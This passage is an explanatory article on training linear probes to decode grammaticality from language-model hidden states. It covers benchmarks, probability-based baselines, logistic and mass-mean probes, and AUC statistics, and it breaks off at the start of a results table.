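# Linear probes for grammatical acceptability in language models, and how the layer is chosen

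## What does it mean to decode grammaticality from a hidden state?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal vectors to test whether they carry some property of the text in an easily readable form. Here the property is grammaticality, meaning whether a sentence conforms to the rules of its language. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on six models in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, and Li and Kim (2026) trained them on 25 in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Both teams report that the vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues also found that their probe mostly did this better than the probability the model assigned to the sentences.

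Researchers look for grammar inside the model, even though its output is much easier to access, because of an old argument in linguistics about the difference between what is grammatical and what is likely.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The models in these studies are all transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then modifies every vector. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model that Wang and colleagues examined, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

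A layer does its work by addition. One part of it, the attention mechanism, brings in information from the vectors at other positions; a second part, a small feed-forward network, processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what was there before:

vector for token *t* after layer ℓ = vector for token *t* after layer ℓ − 1 + output of layer ℓ at *t*

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state for that token at that layer. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so something that layer 5 contributes may still be present at layer 12, though later additions can also outweigh it or cancel it out. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining adjusts the whole network to improve those probabilities and includes no explicit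 objective for judging grammaticality.

In these models, attention at each token reaches only that token and the ones before it. In the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table," the model computes the hidden state at "key" from "The key" alone, so it would be the same if the verb were "is". The error first appears at "are", and hidden states from that point on may reflect it. Only the hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop, draws on the entire sentence, so both teams use it to represent the sentence. When a benchmark marks the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, Li and Kim also use the hidden state at that word. As a control, they use the hidden state one token earlier, because neither version of the sentence contains an error up to that point.

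Decoding grammaticality from a hidden state means recovering the label "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" from that one vector, without looking at the words. It is not obvious in advance that this should work, because the model's task at the full stop is to predict how the next sentence begins, and it could have discarded any trace of an agreement error seven words back. Perhaps careless text tends to continue carelessly, in which case the trace would help with that prediction.

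### Grammaticality, acceptability and likelihood

Grammaticality, acceptability and likelihood are easily confused. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to speakers, which depends on grammaticality but also on other factors, such as whether the sentence makes sense and how hard it is to follow. "The report the lawyer the firm hired wrote vanished" breaks no rule of English, but many readers will reject it. Likelihood is how probable a sentence is in actual text.

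The textbook case for keeping grammaticality and likelihood apart is Noam Chomsky's sentence of 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was vanishingly improbable when Chomsky coined it and which speakers nonetheless recognise as well formed, unlike the same words in reverse order. A newer case comes from Levy, Kim and Fox (2025), whose example Wang and colleagues take over. The sentence about the key and the cabinets is ungrammatical, because the verb should agree with "key". But people make this slip often when a plural noun stands next to the verb. Compare it with a long grammatical sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to explain that the key would no longer fit the keyhole. Almost certainly the first sentence is the likelier of the two, error and all. (Wang and colleagues cite a ratio of 146 trillion to one under GPT-2, an early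 OpenAI model. Their wording makes the long sentence the more probable one, which is the reverse of what their argument needs, so the figure is probably sound and the direction a slip.)

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup>, and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

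### Minimal pairs and the English benchmarks

Researchers usually control for word frequency, length and meaning by testing models on minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible, so these properties are nearly the same in both. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

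Probing studies repeatedly use three English benchmarks. The table lists the size of each as Wang and colleagues used it, with one acceptable and one unacceptable example sentence.

| Benchmark | Sentences | Acceptable | Example of an unacceptable sentence | Example of an acceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 134,000 | 50.0% | The cats licked itself. | The cats licked themselves. |
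| CoLA | 10,657 | 70.4% | Books were sent to each other by the students. | The book was written by John. |
| SyntaxGym | 2,412 | 49.0% | The farmer near the clerks know many people. | The same sentence with "knows" |

BLiMP is the largest by far. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) had linguists write grammar templates, generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 constructions, and checked the labels against crowd-sourced human judgments. The constructions fall into 12 broader phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement or the conditions on reflexive pronouns. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that sentences generated from templates are often implausible in meaning and not very varied in structure.

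CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains single sentences from the linguistics literature, each labeled for acceptability. The two CoLA sentences in the table have little in common, so a method has to judge each sentence on its own to score well. SyntaxGym groups its sentences into small sets that vary one or two features, and its designers took care to avoid implausible sentences. Wang and colleagues treat the SyntaxGym sentences as unpaired.

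BLiMP also avoids a problem with earlier work on CoLA, which required training a classifier on top of the language model and made it hard to tell how much the classifier had contributed. BLiMP compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences in each pair, which needs no classifier. Probing has the same problem as the CoLA work because the probe is itself a trained classifier, and this is a large part of the reason for keeping it simple.

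### Why string probability works inside pairs and fails outside them

String probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer an explanation of why this quantity behaves so differently in the two settings. They imagine that a piece of text comes about in two steps. A speaker settles on a message *m*, with probability P(*m*), and then puts it into words, either according to the grammar (G = 1) or with some error (G = 0). The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

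P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, G) · P(G | *m*) · P(*m*), summed over all messages *m* and both values of G

They then assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, counting paraphrases as different messages for convenience. Errors occur with a small probability of about ε, whatever the message, and produce a string close to the correct one. If K different errors are possible at each step, each error multiplies the string's probability by roughly ε/K.

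For a grammatical string the sum is dominated by the one message that the string correctly expresses, so P(*s*) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(*m*), and since ε is small,

log P(*s*) ≈ log P(*m*)

For the ungrammatical partner *s′*, one slip away, the probability has to come from speakers who meant something nearby and stumbled. With a further assumption, that the messages within one slip of *s′* are together about as probable as *m* up to a constant factor, this gives

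log P(*s′*) ≈ log P(*m*) + log(ε/K) + constant

In a minimal pair, subtracting one sentence's log probability from the other's cancels the message term and leaves only the drop caused by the error, so the comparison isolates grammar. The message terms do not cancel for two unrelated sentences. If an error made a string a thousand times less probable (an invented figure), a flawed sentence would still be a thousand times more probable than a flawless one whose intended message is a million times less common.

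Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical. But GPT-2 assigns the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely mention more than one moon. Similarly, something other than grammar raises the probability of "He went to the store herself" relative to "Cordelia went to the store herself".

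Sentence length alone would make some grammatical sentences less probable than ungrammatical strings. The probabilities of all strings sum to one, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than any given ungrammatical one. Because English has no longest sentence, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than that ungrammatical string.

The framework yields three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

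- The log-probabilities of the two members of a minimal pair should rise and fall together. They do, strongly, and the correlation weakens as the two sentences drift apart in meaning.
- The gap in log-probability within a pair should track the gap in human acceptability ratings. It does in both languages. The correlation again weakens for looser pairs in English, though not clearly in Chinese.
- Once the pairs are broken up and all sentences go into one pool, probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. For GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Pair accuracy for the same models was around 80%.

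Correcting the probabilities for length and word frequency helped somewhat, and even the best of the five scores they tried stayed under that 0.75.

Of these results, the pair accuracy and the match with human ratings provide most of the support for grammatical knowledge. The first finding is weak evidence about grammar because two sentences that share nearly all their words will have similar probabilities under almost any model, including one with no knowledge of syntax. On this account, a model with excellent grammar would produce the third finding, but so would a model with no grammar.

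### The dispute over what models know of grammar

The linguist Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that the distinction between the likely and the grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models, a phrase that both Hu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues quote and respond to. As Li and Kim describe the argument, training maximises the likelihood of a corpus in which ungrammatical sentences are also rare, so likelihood and grammaticality are hard to separate from the start. Katzir supported his claim with prompts on which a chatbot preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

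Evelina Leivada and co-workers argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that can tell good from bad only by comparing closely matched sentences already differs from people. If probability reflected grammar, they add, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without such comparisons. A later paper, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ungrammaticality has a distinctive effect on probability. It took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways: to a rarer but grammatical phrase ("cold beer"), an ungrammatical one ("water cold"), one that was odd given what people normally do ("cold tears"), and one that made no sense ("cold laptops"). If probability tracks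 grammar, the ungrammatical ending should cause the largest drop. Across eight models, however, the nonsensical endings consistently caused a larger drop, and the merely odd endings caused a comparable one. The researchers compare this to a diner's grimace, which could be caused by too much salt or too much oregano.

Hu and colleagues accept most of these facts but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. They argue that "cold laptops" changes the message to a far less probable one, so a large drop is to be expected. They also object to the demand that people and models take the same test, because a method that suits people may be difficult for a model for irrelevant reasons. This is a particular problem with the obvious alternative, asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" would fail that test regardless of what it had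 learned about sentence structure.

Futrell and Mahowald add evidence that is harder to attribute to likelihood. When GPT-2 had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject like "the keys to the cabinet", it favoured the correct verb every time for plural subjects and 79% of the time for singular ones. People producing such sentences get the verb right about 85% of the time. Futrell and Mahowald also cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models on text in which the subject and verb were always adjacent. When a noun came between the two in testing, the models still made the verb agree with the subject rather than the nearest noun. However, Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that an n-gram model, which only counts short sequences of words, does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, so good accuracy on sentence pairs can have a shallow cause.

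Hu and colleagues seem to be right that poor separation by probability does not show an absence of grammatical knowledge. String probability reflects both grammaticality and likelihood, so it can rank sentences badly even if the model has both right. But Leivada and colleagues are also right that one cannot infer grammatical knowledge from this combined measure. Wang and colleagues take this as the reason to examine hidden states. String probability is the end product of a long internal computation, and a model might keep grammaticality and likelihood apart in its hidden states even though its output combines them in a single number. Li and Kim likewise argue that a distinction in the organisation of the hidden states would be stronger evidence than any comparison of probabilities, provided that other sentence properties cannot explain it away.

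Such evidence would not persuade some of the critics. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a reply to Futrell and Mahowald, rejects all their arguments on the ground that human language is a fundamentally different kind of computational system. In another reply, Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland says language models are good candidates as tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. Probing does little to address either objection, since both concern how closely models resemble people. It is relevant to Katzir's narrower claim that the models lack the distinction altogether.

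### What a linear probe is, and why it is kept simple

Write *h* for the hidden state of the last token. A linear probe computes

score(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*

that is, it multiplies each coordinate of *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A score above zero counts as "grammatical" and a score below zero as "ungrammatical". Researchers fit the weights on labelled sentences while the language model itself stays fixed. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and the probe asks how far along that direction a sentence lies. Wang and colleagues find the direction by logistic regression, whereas Li and Kim draw it from the average ungrammatical sentence to the average grammatical one.

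A more powerful classifier would usually score at least as well as a linear probe on its training data, but its success would reveal little about what the language model had already computed. The hidden states must contain a lot of information about the words of a sentence, or the model could not predict what comes next. Given that information and enough labelled examples, a large network could learn to work out subject-verb agreement itself. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it cannot find the subject, find the verb and compare them. If it succeeds on sentences unlike those it was fitted to, the language model must have already done most of this computation and represented the result along a roughly consistent direction.

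A linear probe's simplicity only partly protects against misleading results. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, enough to fit accidental regularities in a small training set or to learn a property that merely tends to accompany grammaticality, such as plausibility or word frequency.

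## How is a grammaticality probe trained and scored?

Training a probe requires labelled sentences and a rule for computing a direction from their hidden states. Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to ordinary text and corrupted copies of it. Li and Kim (July 2026) took sentences from existing collections and compared the average hidden states of each class.

### Making ungrammatical sentences

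BLiMP and CoLA already contain labelled sentences, but Wang and colleagues wanted to keep them for testing. They also worried that a probe trained on such small collections would overfit, or learn quirks of those particular sentences. So they started with 50,000 sentences of ordinary text from the Penn Treebank (here, *Wall Street Journal* articles) and Project Gutenberg books, and treated them all as grammatical. Where a passage contained quotation marks, they kept only the words inside them, which is probably why many of their examples are short lines of dialogue such as "Have you been reading Spencer?"

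They then made one corrupted copy of each sentence, with a different method for each third of the collection:

- Insertion adds one to five random words at random places. "They had to do it" becomes "They had to Krenz do it".
- Deletion removes one to five words. "They allowed this country to be credible" becomes "They allowed to be credible".
- Local shuffling puts five neighbouring tokens into a random order. "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" becomes "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come".

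Any sentence too short for its corruption method was dropped. Corrupting sentences is an established way to get ungrammatical ones, which people seldom write on purpose. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), which introduced CoLA, mentions earlier work that deleted words, inserted them or changed verb endings. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman also generated fake sentences to pre-train their classifiers.

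Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real grammatical errors rarely look like scrambled text, but they count this in favour of their test. If a probe's only training examples of errors are scrambled text and it still detects a subtle agreement error, it cannot have learned that type of error from its training sentences.

Still, crude corruption gives the probe shortcuts. Inserted words are drawn with equal probability from a list of every distinct word in the collection, so "Krenz" is as likely to appear as "the", and most insertions are rare words. Shuffling can put a capitalized word mid-sentence ("you reading Spencer Have been?"). The published procedure can also insert a word after the final full stop or shuffle the full stop away from the end. For sentences of 20 tokens, one of these should happen in roughly 6% of the corrupted copies. The last hidden state then usually belongs to a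 word instead of a punctuation mark, which a probe could easily detect. Such shortcuts may inflate scores on held-out synthetic sentences, but they are of little use on BLiMP, where both sentences in a pair have ordinary words and normal capitalization and punctuation.

Some labels are also wrong. For example, deleting "old" from "The old man slept" leaves a grammatical sentence, but the copy is still labeled ungrammatical. To estimate how often this happens, Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge 5,000 originals and 5,000 corrupted copies. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the copies. These percentages add up to exactly 100%, as they would if Claude had picked the better sentence in each pair. That is an easier task than judging each sentence separately, which would be unlikely to produce a total of exactly 100%.

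The labels may be cleaner than Claude's answers suggest. If 6% of the labels in each class were wrong, even a perfect judge of grammar could order only about 94% of the pairs correctly. Yet the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on BLiMP for comparison ordered 99% of the synthetic pairs correctly. Either Claude was sometimes mistaken, or the probes also respond to traces of corruption that do not make a sentence ungrammatical.

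### The logistic probe

Wang and colleagues ran every sentence through six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and saved the hidden state of the last token. They used only base models, because the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot changes its next-token probabilities and would have made the comparison with string probability harder to interpret. They used 80% of the sentences for training and 20% for validation.

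Next they standardised the vectors. For each coordinate *j* they computed the mean *m*<sub>j</sub> and the standard deviation *s*<sub>j</sub> over the training sentences, and replaced *h*<sub>j</sub> by

(*h*<sub>j</sub> − *m*<sub>j</sub>) / *s*<sub>j</sub>

They used the same means and standard deviations to standardize the hidden states of the validation sentences. Some coordinates of a hidden state vary much more than others, so without standardization the penalty described below would affect them unevenly.

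The probe itself is a logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum from the previous section into a probability,

*p*<sub>i</sub> = σ(*w* · *h*<sub>i</sub> + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>)

and the fitting procedure looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

−(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ *y*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) ] + α‖*w*‖²

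Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one. The first term is the average penalty for the probe's errors. The penalty for a grammatical sentence is 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes get a large penalty. The second term is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant α. It discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of a few sentences. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of α, from 1/4 to 32, at every layer, and kept the layer and value with the best validation AUC.

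They also trained a sparse probe on the hidden states of all layers, joined into one vector. It penalizes the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which forces most weights to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until a chosen share of coordinates, from 0.5% down to 0.01%, kept nonzero weights, and then refitted an ordinary logistic probe on those coordinates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest share is about 13 of 131,000 coordinates.

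### The mass-mean probe

Li and Kim use a method that Marks and Tegmark introduced in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) to separate true statements from false ones. Let μ₁ be the mean hidden state of the grammatical sentences and μ₀ that of the ungrammatical ones. Then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀, and the probe's output is σ(θ · *h*)

This method requires no optimisation and has no penalty to tune. The cut-off for θ · *h* is again zero. If the vectors average to zero and the two classes are equally large, then μ₁ and μ₀ lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, and the rule assigns each vector to the class whose mean is closer.

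Minimal pairs suit this method well. If *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>i</sub>′ are the hidden states of the two members of pair *i*, then θ is the average of the differences *h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>i</sub>′, so whatever the members share, such as their topic, cancels out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses both kinds of probe to detect model behaviours, gives this as the reason for using paired data. For Li and Kim, shared features cancel only partially, at least where their random draws of sentences separate the members of a pair.

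Before fitting, Li and Kim centre the vectors by token. They subtract the average full-stop vector from the hidden state at each full stop, and the average question-mark vector from the hidden state at each question mark. Without centring, θ would point partly from question marks to full stops if questions were ungrammatical more often than statements in the fitting sentences. But if a token appears in only one class, its average includes whatever the model represents about grammaticality, and the subtraction removes that as well.

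In their first experiment, Li and Kim train probes on sentences from LI-Adger, a set of 4,066 examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. In most of their other experiments, the training sentences come from individual benchmark datasets, typically of 2,000 sentences each. They train each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeat each fit 100 times with a new random draw. When they test a probe on the same dataset its training sentences came from, they use only the 400 or so sentences left over.

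Li and Kim compare these 100 results with those of a null probe, which they build in the same way after shuffling the labels of the fitting sentences. The shuffled labels carry no information about grammaticality, so the null probe's accuracy on new sentences shows what the procedure yields by chance. They call a probe successful if its mean accuracy is at least 5 percentage points higher than the null probe's and the difference is significant in a *t*-test corrected for the number of tests.

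The 5-point margin is probably harder to pass than the *t*-test. With 100 runs on each side and a standard deviation of, say, 2 points between runs, a difference of one point would give a *t* of 3.5. The runs also aren't independent, since two draws of 1,600 from the same 2,000 sentences share about 1,280. Li and Kim based the margin on probes at the word before the error, where there is no error to detect yet. Those probes scored between 2.62 points below the null and 1.65 points above it, so 5 points is a cautious threshold. But a "successful" probe may still be right only 55% of the time where guessing would give 50%.

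| | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences | Corrupted copies of ordinary text | Examples from linguistics and benchmarks |
| Fitting sentences per probe | Up to 80,000 | 1,600 |
| Preparation | Standardise each coordinate | Subtract the mean for the same token |
| Direction | Minimises the penalised loss | Difference of class means |
| Layer | Best on the validation set | Always the last |
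| Comparison | String probability | Null probe, string probability |
| Main scores | AUC and pair accuracy | Accuracy at a fixed threshold, pair accuracy |

Li and Kim note that their accuracies are generally lower than those of Wang and colleagues. They attribute this to their simpler probe and fixed layer, and say their aim was to measure how much grammatical information the difference of means contains, not to maximize the score.

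### Why the two probes can find different directions

Both probes compute a weighted sum, but the weights can differ a great deal. Imagine hidden states with only two coordinates. The model represents grammaticality by moving a sentence along the first coordinate: *g* = +1 for grammatical, −1 for ungrammatical. It also represents plausibility, *u*, by moving the sentence along both coordinates at once. So

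*h* = *g* · (1, 0) + *u* · (1, 1)

Take six sentences in which plausibility is unrelated to grammaticality:

| Plausibility *u* | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), and the mass-mean probe uses only the first coordinate. It classifies four of the six sentences correctly, but rejects the implausible grammatical sentence at (−1, −2) and accepts the plausible ungrammatical one at (1, 2).

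A lightly penalised logistic probe learns a direction close to (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The difference is exactly +1 for every grammatical sentence and −1 for every ungrammatical one. The second coordinate takes the same values in both classes, so by itself it contains no information about grammaticality, but subtracting it removes the part of the first coordinate that is due to plausibility.

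Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that best separates the classes, here (1, −1), from the direction along which a sentence must move to change class, here (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the vector of any ungrammatical sentence in the table gives the vector of its grammatical neighbour. The two directions coincide when the model represents other properties at right angles to the one of interest. Logistic regression estimates the separating direction, while the difference of means recovers the direction of class change in this example. Marks and Tegmark prefer the mass-mean probe, which uses the difference of means, for this reason. On true and false statements, it generalised about as well as logistic regression in the larger models they tested, but worse in the smallest.

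Marks and Tegmark also prove how the two are related in an idealised case. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together within a class, then the logistic direction is proportional to

Σ<sup>−1</sup>θ

Multiplying by Σ<sup>−1</sup> corrects for the correlations between coordinates. In the example, the two coordinates rise and fall together within each class, and the correction turns (1, 0) towards (1, −1). The six points are too regular for Σ to have an inverse, so one has to add a little noise first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the same contrast informally, saying that the logistic direction depends on all the training vectors, while the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes.

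The penalty α links the two methods. When α is very large the weights are close to zero, and the solution for two equally large classes is approximately

*w* ≈ (μ₁ − μ₀) / 8α

This is the mass-mean direction, computed on the standardised vectors. As α falls, the logistic probe can make more use of correlations between coordinates. By tuning α, Wang and colleagues therefore also choose how far the probe can move from the difference of means.

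Neither method protects against a property that correlates with grammaticality in the training sentences. If we remove the implausible grammatical sentence and the plausible ungrammatical one from the table, the mass-mean direction for the remaining four points becomes (4, 2), which now includes some plausibility. The first coordinate alone separates these points, so the logistic probe's correction is no longer necessary, and with a light penalty its direction moves close to (1, 0). Both probes then classify the plausible ungrammatical sentence at (1, 2) as grammatical.

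Linear probes also cannot fit some patterns. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and a second coordinate encodes the verb's number in the same way. Grammatical sentences sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and ungrammatical ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so θ is zero. Logistic regression does no better, because the best linear predictor is a constant whenever the class means are equal, by a theorem of Nora Belrose and co-workers that Marks and Tegmark cite. A linear probe can therefore detect agreement only if the model has already compared the subject with the verb and stored the result in a form that makes the class means differ.

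The logistic probe is more likely to overfit than the mass-mean probe. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can normally reproduce any labelling of 1,600 sentences, even if the labels are shuffled. Wang and colleagues train on 80,000 sentences, about 20 per weight, so overfitting is much less of a concern there. In a mass-mean probe, each of 800 grammatical sentences contributes only 1/800 of the class mean, and the method cannot adjust the direction to correct individual errors.

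### Pair accuracy and AUC

A trained probe gives each sentence a score *f*(*s*). Wang and colleagues compare this with a string-probability score, the average log probability per token, which they chose because it worked better than the total. They evaluate both scores in two ways.

For minimal pairs they compute pair accuracy. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the grammatical member of pair *i* and *s*<sub>i</sub>′ the ungrammatical one, this is

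ACC = (1/N) · (number of pairs with *f*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) > *f*(*s*<sub>i</sub>′))

For unpaired sentences they use AUC, which compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one. With *n*₊ grammatical and *n*₋ ungrammatical sentences,

AUC = (1 / *n*₊*n*₋) · Σ Σ [ 1 if *f*(*s*) > *f*(*s*′), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise ]

where *s* runs over the grammatical sentences and *s*′ over the ungrammatical ones. Perfect separation gives 1.

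Pair accuracy and AUC can differ on the same scores. For example, the grammatical sentence might score 0.9 and the ungrammatical one 0.7 in one minimal pair, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another. The grammatical sentence scores higher in both pairs, so pair accuracy is 1.0. AUC compares each grammatical sentence with both ungrammatical ones, and the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so AUC is 0.75. In the fourth, the grammatical sentence at 0.5 scores below the ungrammatical one at 0.7, so no single cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly.

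AUC stands for "area under the curve", here the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of grammatical sentences that score above a cut-off against the share of ungrammatical sentences that do, as the cut-off moves from high to low. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that this area equals the probability of correctly ranking a random diseased patient and a random healthy one, whatever the distribution of the scores.

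In their setting, pair accuracy and AUC measure the same thing because the pairs are random. In BLiMP, the two sentences in a pair are closely matched, and what they share cancels when they are compared with each other but not when they are compared with sentences from other pairs. The two measures therefore differ on BLiMP, for probes as well as for string probability. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, but AUC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, about 4.5 billion comparisons in all, so the matched pairs have almost no effect on it.

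AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so neither the constant *b* nor the function σ affects it. This makes it convenient for comparing a probe's probabilities with average log probabilities. But a probe with a high AUC may still have its cut-off in the wrong place. For example, a probe trained on badly scrambled text might place nearly all sentences with a subtle error on the grammatical side of 0.5 and still rank them below the correct ones. The fixed-threshold accuracy that Li and Kim report would reveal this problem.

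### Why plain accuracy misleads on CoLA

Accuracy is the share of sentences that a classifier labels correctly. On BLiMP, where half the sentences are grammatical, guessing gives 50%. In CoLA, 70.4% are grammatical by the count of Wang and colleagues, so a classifier that always answers "grammatical" has an accuracy of 70.4%. This is higher than the 70% accuracy of a classifier that recognises 70% of the grammatical sentences and 70% of the ungrammatical ones, even though the first classifier ignores the sentence. The first has an AUC of 0.5, since all its comparisons are ties, and the second has an AUC of 0.7.

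When Warstadt and colleagues built CoLA, they noted that accuracy and F1 both favour classifiers biased towards the majority class. (The classifier that labels every sentence "grammatical" has an F1 of 0.83.) They chose the Matthews correlation coefficient instead, which measures the correlation between predicted and true labels and averages zero when the two are unrelated. This coefficient still requires a cut-off, and Wang and colleagues note that string probability has no natural one. A probe does have the decision boundary it learned in training, where its predicted probability is 0.5.

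CoLA's labels sometimes differ from native speakers' judgments, so even a probe that matched speakers perfectly would fall well short of an AUC of 1. Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. On average, the students agreed with the published label 86.1% of the time, and their majority verdict contradicted it for 13% of the sentences. Errors in reading the scanned papers explain perhaps one or two of those 13 percentage points, and the rest may come from missing context or dialect differences.

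### How precise is an AUC?

An AUC from a limited number of sentences is an estimate. Its standard error is roughly how far it would typically move if one drew a new sample of the same size. The comparisons are not independent, because each sentence takes part in many of them. Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this. With *A* for the AUC,

SE = √{ [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₊ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₋ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*n*₊*n*₋) }

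*Q*₁ is the chance that two random grammatical sentences both score above one random ungrammatical sentence. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random grammatical sentence scores above two random ungrammatical ones. One can count both directly from the data, or use an approximation that Hanley and McNeil found to be slightly cautious for areas of 0.8 or more:

*Q*₁ ≈ *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ ≈ 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

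For CoLA, with about 7,503 grammatical and 3,154 ungrammatical sentences, an AUC of 0.80 gives *Q*₁ ≈ 0.667, *Q*₂ ≈ 0.711 and a standard error of 0.004. The 95% confidence interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.792 to 0.808. For SyntaxGym, which has only 2,412 sentences, an AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of 0.011 and an interval of 0.63 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues report intervals about as wide for their probes, up to 0.02 on CoLA and 0.04 to 0.05 on SyntaxGym. Halving the standard error takes four times as many sentences, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

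Pair accuracy has a simpler standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/N) for an accuracy *p* on N independent pairs.

Comparing two AUCs needs more care when both come from the same sentences, as they do for a probe and string probability, or for probes at two layers. A sentence that is hard for one score is often hard for the other, so the two AUCs tend to err in the same direction. Hanley and McNeil (1983), in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*, take account of this correlation *r* between the two areas:

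SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂ )

Two probes might have AUCs on SyntaxGym that differ by 0.02, each with a standard error of 0.011. Ignoring the correlation between the AUCs gives a standard error of 0.016 for the difference, so the gap could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.007, and the gap is nearly three times that. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this correlation, so it can miss real differences.

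All these formulas treat the sentences as independent draws, which suits BLiMP poorly because its 134,000 sentences come from only 67 constructions. For an AUC of 0.76 on the full set, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.001, but this measures only how much the AUC would change with new sentences from the same templates. The AUC varies much more between kinds of grammatical error. Wang and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B has an AUC of 0.94 for agreement between determiners and nouns ("these dogs") and 0.64 for errors with quantifiers. If we treat BLiMP's 12 phenomena as a random sample of English grammar, the standard error of the average AUC is about 0.027, some twenty times larger.

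## How well do the probes judge sentences unlike their training data?

Wang and colleagues trained their probes to tell ordinary sentences from scrambled ones, so most kinds of errors in BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym were not in the training data. The probes still scored higher than string probability for all six models on all three benchmarks, though the margin ranged from large to almost zero.

Each cell gives the 95% interval for string probability, then for the probe. A single number means both ends of the interval round to the same value.

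| Model | BLiMP, AUC | BLiMP, pair accuracy | CoLA, AUC | SyntaxGym, AUC |
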